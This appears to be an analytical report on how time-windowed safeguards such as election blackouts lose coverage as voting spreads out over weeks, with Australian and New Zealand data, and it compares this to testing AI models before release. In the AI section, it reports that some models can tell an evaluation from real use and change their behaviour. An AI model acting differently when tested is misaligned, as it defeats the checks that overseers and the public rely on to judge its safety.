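# How time-windowed safeguards erode when the protected decision spreads over a longer period

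## What is a time-windowed safeguard, and how can it erode?

A time-windowed safeguard is a rule or check that applies only during a fixed period or at a fixed moment. Electoral blackout laws, for example, ban campaigning, election advertising, election coverage or the publication of opinion polls for a set time before or during polling. Suppose that a country bans election advertisements on radio and television for the last three days of a campaign, and one voter mails a completed ballot ten days before the ban begins. Even if every broadcaster obeys the ban, it comes too late to affect this voter's choice, which was made while the advertisements were still running.

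The ban in the example is close to a real one. According to ACMA's *Election and referendum blackout periods*, a guidance page from Australia's media regulator, radio and television stations may not carry election advertisements from the end of the Wednesday before polling day until the polls close. Australians vote on a Saturday, so the ban lasts three days. That is long by international standards, since ACE's *News Blackouts*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of election practice, gives the usual length of a blackout on campaign news as 24 hours or less. Blackouts are meant to give voters some time to reflect without the noise of the media.

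The *protected decision* is the choice a safeguard is meant to shield or inform, such as casting a vote in an election or putting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to use. The *trigger* is the event that makes the safeguard apply. It can be a date, such as that Wednesday, or an act, such as releasing or changing an AI model. *Coverage* is the share of protected decisions that people make while the safeguard applies, so a blackout has full coverage if everyone votes during it and none if everyone votes before it. *Erosion* is a loss of protection while the rule stays the same. A *continuous safeguard*, the main alternative to a window, applies for as long as people are making protected decisions.

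Coverage sets an upper limit on how many decisions a safeguard can protect, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguard works on the decisions it reaches. A blackout could cover every vote in the country and still help nobody if voters didn't need the pause.

### Voting before election day

The voter in the example voted by post. The other common way to vote early is advance voting, in which people vote in person at a polling place before election day. *Special Voting Arrangements* (Barrat, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, describes it as close to ordinary voting, with staff who check the voter's identity, hand over a ballot paper and supervise the room. Advance polling places normally open between a few weeks and a few days before election day. Some countries admit every voter, while others require a reason such as work,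 illness or travel.

Postal voting also does away with the polling place. The voter receives a paper ballot, marks it at home and sends it back in an envelope with identifying details. Barrat and colleagues include ballots that voters drop into a secure box or hand in at a polling station, sometimes on election day. This makes it harder to estimate how many postal votes a blackout covers, because officials can record when an envelope arrives but not when the voter made the choice. Someone who hands in a ballot on election morning may have marked it the night before, during a three-day blackout, while someone whose ballot spent a week in the mail marked it before the blackout began.

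The meaning of "early voting" varies between countries, so figures for it may count different things. ACE's *Basic Issues* uses the term for both in-person and mail voting, whereas Barrat and colleagues use it only for in-person voting, which some countries call pre-poll voting.

Both methods exist to make voting easier, especially for people who cannot get to a polling station on election day. Their effect on blackouts is a by-product. Barrat and colleagues ask whether, as more people vote ahead of time, "the quiet period still has meaning".

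### Why lawmakers choose windows

A fixed date is useful, even though votes can easily fall outside the period it sets, largely because it takes little work to follow and enforce. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content a court or an official settles after people have acted. "No election advertisements after Wednesday" is a rule, while "No unfair advertising while voters are making up their minds" would be a standard. Rules tend to take more work to write but less to follow and apply. A station manager can check the date on a calendar, and a regulator who suspects a breach needs little more than a recording and the time it aired. Competitors and viewers can spot a breach too.

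Windows also spare officials from judging one advertiser against another. In *Animal Defenders International v The United Kingdom* (2013), a case about the British ban on political advertising on television and radio, the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that a prohibition that required officials to distinguish case by case between advertisers and advertisements might not be feasible and could lead to uncertainty. The British ban was permanent, so this reasoning supports bright-line rules in general more than windows in particular, though a window is a very clear example of such a rule.

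Where a blackout is law, as ACE points out, a regulator has to spend resources policing it, and even a short ban can confuse people who mean to comply. In Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1998, the media commission enforced a blackout vigorously and concluded that most breaches came from uncertainty about how to apply the rules. One channel had shown candidates at polling stations and named their parties, which the rules prohibited.

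A window imposes the same hours of silence on every party, but it treats voters equally only if they vote at about the same time. In *Election Time*, an article on the timing of American elections, Thompson (2004) called voting together simultaneity and grounded it in democratic values. Thompson argued that if citizens have only the information they would have had when voting together, no citizen's choice is worth more than another's. When part of the electorate votes three weeks early, the same three days of silence reach some voters and miss others. Thompson took simultaneity as a reason against expanding early voting. Nearly two decades later, Barrat and colleagues judged that the worldwide move towards voting outside the traditional polling day was probably irreversible. If they are right, lawmakers who care about equal protection will have to reconsider the window rather than early voting.

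### Erosion as a kind of policy drift

Political scientists call the wider phenomenon policy drift. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define it as a substantial change in a policy's effects without any change in the formal rules or their interpretation, because circumstances around the policy have changed. They distinguish it from conversion, in which officials adapt an existing policy to new purposes, often by reinterpreting it, and from layering, in which lawmakers add a new policy on top of the old one. Conversion and layering both require someone to act, but drift does not. It would be conversion if a regulator began to read "broadcast" as including online video, and layering if a parliament kept its blackout and added a separate advertising rule for the weeks of advance voting.

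Erosion is narrower than drift, because drift can also enlarge a policy's effects, as Galvin and Hacker find for American welfare and disability insurance. People who gain from drift may deliberately block an update, but lawmakers may also lack the votes for one or have other priorities, so a fall in coverage is poor evidence of what anyone intended.

The rigidity that makes a time window easy to enforce also makes it liable to drift. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023), a study of American court cases, distinguishes two forms of rigidity in rules. The first is a fixed number. In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax on machine guns and certain other firearms. That was worth more than $4,000 in 2023 money, enough to keep most people from owning one. In 2023 the tax was still $200, so it had lost about 95 per cent of its value. The second is a fixed category, such as the old rule that American states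 could collect sales tax only from companies with a physical presence in the state, which online shopping made obsolete.

A broadcast advertising blackout contains both a number (three days) and a category (broadcasters). Either can become outdated while the other still works. *Litigating Policy Drift* offers no neutral test for whether the rule should be updated, since a rule that looks outdated to one side can look stable and firm in its purpose to the other.

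### Three ways for a window to lose force

The decision can move outside the window, as it did for the voter who posted a ballot ten days early. This can happen even when the advertising rules work perfectly. This report is about that change in timing, which is easily confused with two other changes that have weakened blackouts over the same decades.

One of them is a change of channel, where advertising moves to a medium the rule doesn't cover. The Australian blackout binds only broadcasters, so a person who votes on election day, Saturday, can spend the three days of the blackout looking at election advertisements on a phone. That vote still falls inside the window, so coverage has not dropped, but the voter sees the advertising anyway. ACE says a blackout "becomes meaningless" once voters have the internet or international television. That goes too far for voters who still get most of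 their political advertising from domestic television, but a blackout clearly weakens as advertising moves to other channels.

People can also avoid the window by changing when they act. A party that knows the ban starts on Wednesday night can buy more advertising for Wednesday afternoon. Barrat and colleagues describe advertising just before a silence period as a customary part of a campaign. The voter still votes on election day and the advertisement still runs on television, but it runs a few hours or days earlier, and the reply that an opponent might have broadcast now falls within the ban.

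The moving decision, the change of channel and retiming can each occur without the others. If the internet disappeared, early postal votes would still be cast outside the blackout. If everyone went back to voting on one day, people would still see advertisements on their phones. The Wednesday rush could continue after both changes. The evidence for each also differs. Voting dates bear on the moving decision, advertising spending by medium on the change of channel, and daily advertising volume on retiming. A fall in television advertising in the last week of a campaign does not by itself show how many people had already voted.

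People who argue about blackouts often conflate these points. One example is Free TV's *Submission Parliamentary Inquiry into the 2025 Federal Election* (2026). Free TV represents Australia's commercial broadcasters, which lose advertising revenue during the blackout, and its submission argues both that the growth of advance voting undermines the "cooling off" purpose and that political spending moves to unregulated digital platforms. Both claims may well be true, but evidence for one doesn't prove the other, and they call for different remedies. Extending the ban to online platforms would address the shift in spending but do nothing for the voter who posted a ballot ten days early. A longer ban would cover more early votes, but it would leave online advertising untouched and probably move the Wednesday rush to an earlier date.

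The three can also make one another worse. If parties crowd their advertising into the last days before a ban, people who vote on those days see the most of it.

### The life of an AI model

An AI model usually has a release date, and much of its safety testing happens just before it. Knowing what happens to a model before and after that date helps show what this testing can cover.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the science, developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model's behaviour with further training, and alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. So some testing happens long before developers consider a release date.

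The company may then use the model internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. At this stage the system does real work, such as writing the company's software or analysing its experiments, and the company may or may not release it to outsiders later. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used inside the companies that build them before they are used anywhere else.

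Testing for release usually overlaps with this internal use. A company may then choose a staged release, giving the model to selected outside users before the public. In a general release, anyone can use the model through an app or an interface for other software, and some developers also publish its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, for download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers keep fine-tuning models after release and connect them to outside sources of information, and capabilities can build up over successive rounds of training. After six months, the model people use may differ a good deal from the one testers examined.

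In practice, the steps often overlap and repeat, and the start of internal use can be especially hard to date. Kwon and Casper observe that a model may pass gradually from an experiment to something staff rely on, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. In their view, a check before deployment works when deployment is a discrete event.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release to outside users. Testers check, for instance, whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and whether its refusals hold up when a user tries to get round them. The company may run the tests itself or bring in outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, compares the practice with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. METR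 argues that the comparison holds as long as most of the danger comes from customers, but fails where a model can do harm during training or internal use. It still considers pre-deployment testing probably necessary, but insufficient, even though it evaluates models itself.

In blackout terms, release is the trigger and putting the model to use is the protected decision. That decision moves outside the window when staff rely on a model before the tests, or when the company changes it afterwards and people keep using it. AI also has a problem similar to retimed conduct. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about the expert survey, reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This weakens the test within its own window. A better-disguised test might fix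 that, but it would not help if the company had already been using the model internally for two months.

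## What were electoral blackouts meant to do, and did they do it?

The word "blackout" covers at least four kinds of rule. The broadest is a general campaign silence, which stops parties and candidates from campaigning and often stops the media from reporting on them. In France, candidates may not make public statements or give interviews for 44 hours, from midnight on Friday until the last polls close at 8 p.m. on Sunday (Jeangène Vilmer, *The Macron Leaks Operation*, 2019). Croatia's silence starts 24 hours before election day and lasts until the polls close. *What is electoral silence?* (Transparency International Hrvatska, 2021) lists fines of 3,000 to 500,000 kunas, or roughly €400 to €66,000. Lengths are hard to compare because some lists count polling day and others seem to count only the time before it. ACE, for instance, puts France among the countries with a silence of 24 hours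 or less.

Some blackouts, such as Australia's three-day advertising ban, bind only broadcasters. Ireland's blackout covered on-air discussion of election issues from 2 p.m. on the day before the vote until the polls closed, usually at 10 p.m. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, sets out those hours in its *Response to Consultation and Decision Paper* (2024), which also abolished the rule.

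A third kind of ban applies to opinion polls. Italian law forbids publishing them in the 15 days before a vote. Canada once banned new polls for the last three days of a federal campaign, and now bans them only on polling day. The fourth kind applies to exit polls, in which researchers ask people how they voted as they leave the polling station. Britain and Germany make it an offence to publish one before voting ends, which is at 10 p.m. in Britain and 6 p.m. in Germany.

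### Which purposes depend on timing

The usual justification for a campaign silence is that it gives voters time to reflect. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, describes it in its *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* as a short period for voters "to absorb and digest all the information received during the election campaign". International standards collected by the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, suggest that parties should normally stop active campaigning one or two days before polling. To serve that purpose, the silence has to fall between the campaign and each voter's decision.

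Blackouts are also meant to prevent claims that nobody has time to answer. If a candidate accuses an opponent of fraud on the eve of the vote, voters may hear the accusation but not the reply. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave this reason for refusing new political advertisements in the last week of the 2020 American campaign, writing that "there may not be enough time to contest new claims" (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook, Google Political Ad Bans Not Effective, Researchers Say*). A ban on late opinion polls has a similar aim, since other pollsters need time to point out a bad sample. The risk depends on the time between the claim and the vote, so the risky period comes earlier for anyone who votes early.

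Equality between rich and poor campaigns depends much less on timing. A wealthy party can buy more advertising than a poor one, and a three-day ban narrows that gap only while it lasts. A spending cap, or a permanent broadcast ban like Britain's, narrows it throughout the campaign. A three-day ban would therefore be a strange way to pursue equality unless advertising in those days had far more effect than earlier advertising.

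The last common purpose, public order, depends mostly on where campaigning happens. Campaigners who crowd round the entrance to a polling station can intimidate voters or start fights. The Venice Commission notes that some countries without a silence period, including Denmark and the United Kingdom, still restrict election-day campaigning in the media or in and near polling stations. Restrictions around polling stations can also apply at advance polling places on every day they open, so early voting in person need not weaken them. They don't protect someone who fills in a postal ballot at home while a relative watches.

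Exit-poll bans have the separate purpose of keeping people who have not yet voted from learning how others voted, so they need to last until the final vote is cast.

Papua New Guinea cannot fit its voting into a short window, so polling moves around the country over two weeks. Campaigning and even the reporting of results continue throughout. ACE reports that there is no blackout and that civil society groups worry about the influence of campaigning on people who are still voting.

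### How fast persuasion fades

Even if everyone votes on the same day, an advertising blackout can protect voters from late persuasion only if advertisements in the last days would have changed some votes. The blackout helps more if the effect of earlier advertisements fades while it lasts. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in the United States.

The best-known experiment took place in Texas in January 2006, during Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with the campaign to spend about $2 million on television and radio advertising for the experiment (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). According to J-PAL's summary of the study, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, they randomly assigned start dates in 18 of 20 media markets and varied the amount of television time,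 also at random. Interviewers phoned about 1,000 registered voters a day and asked whom they preferred, without mentioning the advertisements.

Perry's standing rose by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the television advertisements ran. The effect in the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero. Radio advertisements had no significant effect. Gerber and colleagues concluded that the television advertisements worked mostly by priming, meaning they briefly brought certain considerations to mind without changing viewers' lasting opinion of the candidate.

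A week is too coarse a unit for judging a blackout of one to three days. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) estimated the daily decay of advertising effects by matching voter surveys with advertising records from each media market. An advertisement's effect had a half-life of about four days in the 2000 presidential election, but only one to two days in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. The initial effect was larger in those lower-level races. In a simulation where one candidate ran twice as many advertisements as the other, the same-day gain was about 2.5 points in a lower-level race and half a point in a presidential one.

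These half-lives allow an estimate of what a blackout could do. If an effect has a half-life of *h* days, the share left after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*). An Australian who votes at midday on polling day, a Saturday, votes two and a half days after the last permitted television advertisement. Under a French or Croatian silence, the gap is a day and a half.

| Half-life of the effect | Left after 1.5 days | Left after 2.5 days |
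|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 35% | 18% |
| 2 days | 59% | 42% |
| 4 days | 77% | 65% |
| 11 days | 91% | 85% |

The last row is there because the estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the decay. For the presidential race, Hill and colleagues got a half-life of two days from one curve and 11 days from another. The curves that fitted best fell steeply at first and then flattened, so a constant half-life probably understates how much an effect fades in the first day or two. Even so, one day of silence looks too short to remove most of a presidential advertisement's effect, while three days could remove most of the effect of an advertisement in a race for governor.

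A blackout also keeps new advertisements off the air, and this may matter more. Of the presidential advertising effects that remained on election day in 2000, about half came from the last week and half from the five weeks before that. So a complete ban on advertising in the last three days could have removed at most about half of those effects, and less if the parties had bought more airtime just before it began.

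All of this assumes that late campaigning persuades people. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argue that it mostly doesn't. They combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, covering letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising. Their best guess was that contact within two months of a general election persuaded about one voter in 800. Earlier contact often changed minds, but the effect had disappeared by election day. In Ohio in 2016, for example, canvassing in late August raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate, but the increase was gone by election day. A later round of the same canvassing had no detectable effect on that race.

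Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the final weeks voters have heard the arguments from other sources and can rely on party labels. Late contact still works when the ballot has no party labels. Across the ballot measures they examined, where people vote on a proposal rather than a candidate, it moved the result by about 3.2 points on average. In a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, doorstep canvassing raised support for one candidate by about 11 points. The estimate was still about nine points in the last week of the campaign, more than a month after the visits, though by then it was too imprecise to rule out zero. An effect that lasts that long would last much longer than a blackout.

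This is hard to reconcile with Hill and colleagues' finding that late advertising affected the presidential vote in 2000. The disagreement may come partly from method, since Hill and colleagues relied on natural variation in advertising, while Kalla and Broockman relied mainly on experiments. American voters have also become more partisan since 2000. And Kalla and Broockman had only two estimates for television advertising close to a general election, so their result is much better supported for letters and canvassing than for television, which Australia's blackout covers.

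*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, comes closest to directly testing an advertising blackout. For six weeks before the 2020 American election, the researchers removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users, in a study of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements went to supporters of the candidate's own party, and 46 per cent of those on Facebook asked for donations, while only 26 per cent tried to persuade. Participants could still see political advertising elsewhere, and people around them still saw it on Facebook, so the study doesn't show what would happen if political advertising stopped across a whole country.

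In a general election between well-known parties, an advertising blackout therefore probably prevents little persuasion, because the advertising persuades few voters. It can prevent more in a primary or a referendum. None of these studies measured whether people think harder about their vote on a day without campaigning, as the reflection argument assumes. The closest evidence is that users who went six weeks without political advertisements knew no more about the election than other users.

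### The move to online advertising

Parliament introduced the Australian blackout in 1983, long before most people had the internet. Free TV Australia's submission to the inquiry into the 2025 election cites press reports of how much campaigning now falls outside the blackout. Parties and affiliated groups spent more than A$39 million on Facebook, YouTube and Google search advertising between 28 March and 2 May 2025, the day before the election. Over the six months before the vote, political advertisers spent A$75.9 million with Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For the 2022 election, the Australia Institute counted A$12.5 million on Facebook and Instagram in two months. These figures cover different platforms and periods, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

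Free TV wants Parliament to repeal the blackout, and its members stand to gain, so its argument deserves some care. It says parties "simply transfer" their spending online once the ban begins. But it also acknowledges that parties spent much of the money before then, and it gives no figure for the blackout days. If parties had spent the A$39 million evenly, they would have spent about A$1.1 million a day online, including during the blackout. That is enough to show that the ban leaves a lot of advertising untouched, but proving a transfer would require daily spending figures for each medium before and after Wednesday midnight.

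Rod Sims, a more independent witness, gave the claim some support. As head of Australia's competition regulator, he told a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 that the blackout was "quite a profitable time" for digital platforms.

Lawmakers could extend the ban to paid online advertising, since a platform can switch advertisements off. Free TV objects that voters would still see candidates' own posts, news reports and text messages from parties. The Venice Commission describes a similar difficulty in *Principles for a Fundamental Rights-Compliant Use of Digital Technologies in Electoral Processes*, which is that online material stays available without anyone having to act. A voter can watch a party's month-old video on the eve of the election, even though the party has done nothing that day that a regulator could forbid.

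Facebook's own ban on new political advertisements in 2020 has also been criticized. According to Hendrix, two researchers at Duke University concluded that the platforms' bans around that election were not necessarily effective and had several harmful side effects.

It is less clear how much the move online matters to voters, because evidence that money has escaped a ban does not show that voters have been harmed. Allcott and colleagues found no measurable effect from taking political advertisements off Facebook for six weeks, so a few extra days of online advertisements in Australia may do more to reduce broadcasters' income than to impair voters' judgement. Australian campaigns may differ from American ones, however.

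### When silence blocks the reply

A blackout can itself do harm when a damaging story breaks just before it starts. On Friday 5 May 2017, two days before the French presidential run-off between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, hackers released emails and other files from Macron's campaign. Links appeared on the message board 4chan at 8:35 p.m., and WikiLeaks spread them further an hour later. Jeangène Vilmer reports that the hashtag #MacronLeaks reached 47,000 tweets within three and a half hours of its first use. Johnstone writes in *Fake news failed to rock French election* that the campaign got a statement to newsrooms four minutes before the blackout began. After that, Macron could not legally make a public statement until the polls closed on Sunday evening.

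The blackout also limited coverage of the leak itself. PBS reported at the time that the election commission urged the media and the public not to pass the files on. Fortune (2017) found that television news channels did not cover the hack, although the newspaper *Libération* featured it prominently on its website. *Le Monde* decided not to publish any of the documents before the vote, partly because there were too many to check. In a statement quoted in iMediaEthics' *Why Le Monde Won't Publish Macron Leaks until after May 7*, the paper gave more weight to the timing, which seemed designed to damage the vote while the people concerned were legally barred from responding.

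The blackout both kept the leaked documents off television and prevented Macron from answering the people discussing them on Twitter. Jeangène Vilmer thinks the hackers timed the leak this way because the blackout left social media as the main place to talk about it.

Macron already had a large lead in the polls and won by 32 points, so the result can't show whether the silence helped or hurt. According to the Atlantic Council's *How to weather a hack*, Jeangène Vilmer attributes the leak's failure to good preparation by the government and the campaign, and to mistakes by the leakers. In a close race, the lost right of reply could have mattered a great deal.

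Coimisiún na Meán had this case in mind when it weighed the Irish rule. It accepted that silence limits the reach of misleading material released at the last minute. But silence also stops broadcasters, whom the public trusts more than most sources, from correcting that material. Ireland had a smaller incident in 2024, when legal advice to the government leaked on the afternoon before two referendums. The regulator found no evidence about whether the leak affected the result.

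### The free-speech objection

American judges noticed the problem with replies half a century before the Macron leak. In November 1962, the Alabama newspaper *Birmingham Post-Herald* printed an election-day editorial urging readers to vote for a new form of city government. The authorities arrested its editor, James E. Mills, under a state law that made electioneering on election day a crime, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mills v. Alabama*.

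Alabama's highest court upheld the law, reasoning that a one-day ban was a minor limit on the press and protected the public from "confusive last-minute charges and countercharges" that nobody would have time to answer. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), calling the law an obvious and flagrant abridgment of press freedom. It also found that the law did not prevent unanswerable charges. A newspaper could still print one the day before the election, and the law would then forbid the other side to answer on election day.

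Justice Douglas observed that election-day editorials had stopped throughout Alabama once the editor's prosecution began, according to Lexplug's case summary, *Mills v. Alabama*. The Court did not rule out every restriction on polling day, since it left open the states' power to keep order in and around polling places.

The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result, by five votes to three, in *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), which concerned the three-day ban on new opinion polls. The majority accepted that protecting voters from inaccurate late polls was a legitimate aim, but found the ban too broad because it suppressed good polls along with bad ones. They thought that requiring newspapers to publish a poll's methods would have intruded less. The dissenting judges thought the ban was a modest way to keep voters from relying on a poll that nobody had had time to check.

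Defenders of blackouts argue more generally that a silence is short, treats all parties alike, and follows weeks in which everyone has been free to speak. Most Council of Europe member states have a blackout, according to the Venice Commission, so the American position is far from universal. A right of reply doesn't solve everything either, because a reply issued on election morning may reach only some of the people who heard the charge.

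This defence is reasonable as long as the silence gives voters something in return. Ireland's regulator still considered election integrity a legitimate reason to restrict speech, but it decided that the broadcast ban was no longer necessary because so much election news now reached people online. Early voting strengthens the same objection, since broadcasters must stay silent for just as long even when half their audience has already voted.

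## How much of the vote does a blackout still cover?

Official counts of early votes make it possible to estimate how much of the audience has already voted when a blackout begins. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of all votes that people have cast by time *t*. It is 0 before voting opens and 1 when the last polls close. For a blackout that runs from time *a* to time *b*,

coverage = *F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*)

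If 30 per cent have voted before the blackout begins, its coverage can't exceed 70 per cent.

The protection also depends on how many campaign messages the ban stops. It can be no greater than coverage multiplied by the share of messages the ban reaches. If coverage is 60 per cent and the ban reaches half of all messages, the limit is 30 per cent. The relevant share is of the messages that people who have yet to vote would otherwise receive. If heavy television viewers tend to vote early, a television ban blocks less of what the remaining voters see than television's share of all advertising suggests.

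### Australia in 2025

Australia's last federal election was on Saturday 3 May 2025, so the broadcast blackout began at midnight at the end of Wednesday 30 April. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *2025 Federal Election Report* (2025), officials counted 16,409,748 votes for the House of Representatives, of which 7,245,293 were cast on election day.

Pre-poll centres, where Australians vote early in person, had opened on Tuesday 22 April. The Point's *The campaign rolls on for another 10 days* (2025) reported that about 542,000 people voted that day, a record for a first day. The Australia Institute (2025), a think tank, used the commission's daily counts to put the total at 4.8 million by the end of Wednesday 30 April, when the blackout began. On Friday another 1,098,820 people voted, the most ever in one day at early voting centres.

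| By the end of | In-person votes so far | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 22 April | 0.54 million | 3% |
| Thursday 24 April | 1.78 million | 11% |
| Tuesday 29 April | 4.0 million | 24% |
| Wednesday 30 April (blackout begins) | 4.8 million | 29% |
| Thursday 1 May | 5.68 million | 35% |
| Friday 2 May | 6.78 million | 41% |
| Saturday 3 May (polls close) | 14.02 million | 85% |

The Saturday share minus the Wednesday share gives the in-person votes cast during the blackout, about 56 per cent of all votes. Most of the votes missing from the last row are postal. The rest, a little over 1 per cent, came mainly from mobile polling teams and voters overseas.

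Fifty-six per cent of Australians who voted did so before election day. Nearly two million of them voted on the Thursday or Friday, after broadcasters had stopped carrying election advertisements, so the blackout covered more than the remaining 44 per cent of votes. Those Thursday and Friday votes made up about 29 per cent of the pre-poll total that Free TV Australia cites in its case against the blackout.

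It is harder to tell how many postal votes were marked during the blackout. The commission began delivering ballot packs on Monday 14 April. Voters had to complete and sign their ballots by 6 p.m. on election day, but the commission accepted envelopes for another 13 days. It eventually counted 2,167,417 postal votes, or 13 per cent of the total. SBS, a public broadcaster, reported on the Friday before the election that 1.5 million had already come back. Nearly all of those voters must have marked their ballots before the blackout or in its first hours. The other 670,000 or so could have marked theirs at any time up to Saturday evening. Total coverage is therefore between 56 per cent, if none of them did so during the blackout, and 60 per cent, if all of them did.

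The Australian blackout missed roughly two votes in five, though the proportion varied a good deal around the country. According to The Tally Room's blog post *Turnout is up, and election day is down*, which used a nearly complete count, 58.8 per cent of Tasmanians voted on election day, so the blackout covered at least that share of voters there. In Queensland, 63.85 per cent voted early. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Downloads and statistics* page has daily pre-poll counts for every centre, which researchers could use to estimate the blackout's coverage of in-person votes in a single seat.

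### How coverage has changed

Many published figures give early voting as a share of enrolment, meaning everyone on the electoral roll. In a series by the election analyst Antony Green, reproduced by Free TV, pre-poll votes rose from 29.1 per cent of enrolment in 2019 to 32.2 per cent in 2022 and 37.5 per cent in 2025. The coverage formula requires a share of votes cast, because people who don't vote make no choice for the blackout to protect. Pre-poll votes made up 36.5 per cent of votes cast in 2022, according to The Tally Room, and almost 42 per cent in 2025, according to the commission. Comparing the 2022 share of enrolment with the 2025 share of votes cast would make a rise of about five points look like one of about ten.

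Postal voting jumped from 8.5 per cent of votes in 2019 to 14.6 per cent in 2022, after the pandemic began, according to The Tally Room's *Early voting is holding at very high levels*. It has since slipped back slightly.

In 2022, just over 51 per cent of voters voted early. About 1.7 million of them did so in person on the last two days, casting roughly 11 per cent of all votes. Adding those to the election-day votes gives a rough estimate of 60 per cent coverage before any postal votes, compared with 56 per cent in 2025. Coverage therefore fell by about four points in three years, although the blackout's wording and length had not changed.

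Shortening the early voting period did not bring people back to election day. Australians had three weeks of pre-poll voting up to 2019 and have had two since 2022. Public holidays cut this further in 2025, but pre-poll centres still took more votes than ever. A shorter period can still increase the share of votes a blackout covers if it pushes people who would have voted three weeks early into the final days.

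Lengthening the blackout would also raise coverage, but only slowly. Starting it one day earlier in 2025 would have added about 800,000 votes, or five percentage points. To cover every postal vote, it would have had to start on 14 April, when the first ballot packs went out. That would have banned election advertising on radio and television for more than half of the campaign, which began on 28 March.

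### The length of the silence

A vote on Thursday morning and a vote on Saturday afternoon count equally as covered by the blackout, but the Thursday voter has had only a few hours without broadcast advertisements. If the blackout is meant to let the effect of earlier advertising fade, the Saturday voter benefits much more.

The difference can be calculated using the half-lives that Hill and colleagues estimated for advertising. Suppose an advertisement runs just before the blackout and its effect has a half-life of two days. The effect will have fallen by 16 per cent by midday on Thursday, 41 per cent by midday on Friday and 58 per cent by midday on Saturday. The average loss across the whole electorate is 29 per cent if each day's loss is weighted by the number of people who voted in person that day, and the loss for every other vote is counted as zero. If everyone had voted on Saturday,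 the average would have been 58 per cent.

By this measure, the 2025 blackout allowed about half as much fading as it would have with a single day of voting. The result is almost the same whether the half-life is one day or four. It is slightly lower than the coverage figure because the early votes inside the window were cast near its beginning.

The second factor, *m*, reduces the protection further because Australia's ban does not cover newspapers, billboards or online platforms. No one has a reliable total for all the campaign messages a voter receives, so any value of *m* is a guess. If broadcasters carried half of them, protection in 2025 would be at most 28 to 30 per cent. If they carried a third, it would be at most about 20 per cent.

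### New Zealand's single day

New Zealand bans campaigning on election day only, so coverage is simply the share of people who vote that day.

| Election | Voted in advance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47% | 53% |
| 2020 | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| 2023 | 61.4% | 38.6% |
| 2026 (preliminary) | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The decline has been uneven. Advance voting surged in 2020, during the pandemic, then fell back in 2023, and coverage rose by more than six points although the length of the ban had not changed. Most of that gain disappeared in the election of 7 November 2026.

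The 2026 figure comes from the country's Electoral Commission, as reported in News Wire's *NZ election turnout 74.6%, second lowest on record* (2026). It seems to leave out special votes, which include those of people voting outside their own electorate or from overseas. The blogger David Farrar's *Advance vs E-Day votes* (2026) lists 1,627,337 advance votes out of the 2,418,565 party votes counted on election night. That is also 67.3 per cent, but the commission estimated that 399,365 special votes were still uncounted.

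With special votes included, the ban covered between 28 and 41 per cent of all votes. It covered 28 per cent if every special voter voted early, and 41 per cent if the only early votes, out of an estimated 2.83 million votes in total, were the nearly 1.67 million advance votes that News Wire reported before the polls opened on Saturday. The true figure is probably nearer the middle, because the daily advance counts exclude overseas votes, according to the Electoral Commission's *Voting statistics* page, and many of those probably arrived before election day.

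Even the top of this range is well below the Australian figure. This is partly because New Zealanders vote early more often than Australians do, and partly because Australia's ban is two days longer, which added about 12 points of coverage in 2025. But New Zealand's general ban on campaigning covers more kinds of message than Australia's ban on broadcast advertising, so its lower coverage doesn't by itself mean that its voters get less protection.

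### Who votes early

Early voters differ from the electorate as a whole, so a blackout that misses two votes in five may miss a larger share of one party's supporters than of another's. The kinds of people who vote early also vary by country and by voting method.

The Australia Institute's *The rise of early voting in Australian elections* reports that postal voters are older on average than other voters and have historically favoured conservative parties. The pandemic weakened this pattern in 2022, when it led a wider range of people to vote by post, but postal votes still decided some close seats in 2025. In the Melbourne seat of Goldstein, 60 per cent of postal voters preferred the Liberal candidate, Tim Wilson, to the independent, Zoe Daniel. Wilson was behind on every other type of vote and was expected to win by fewer than 200 votes.

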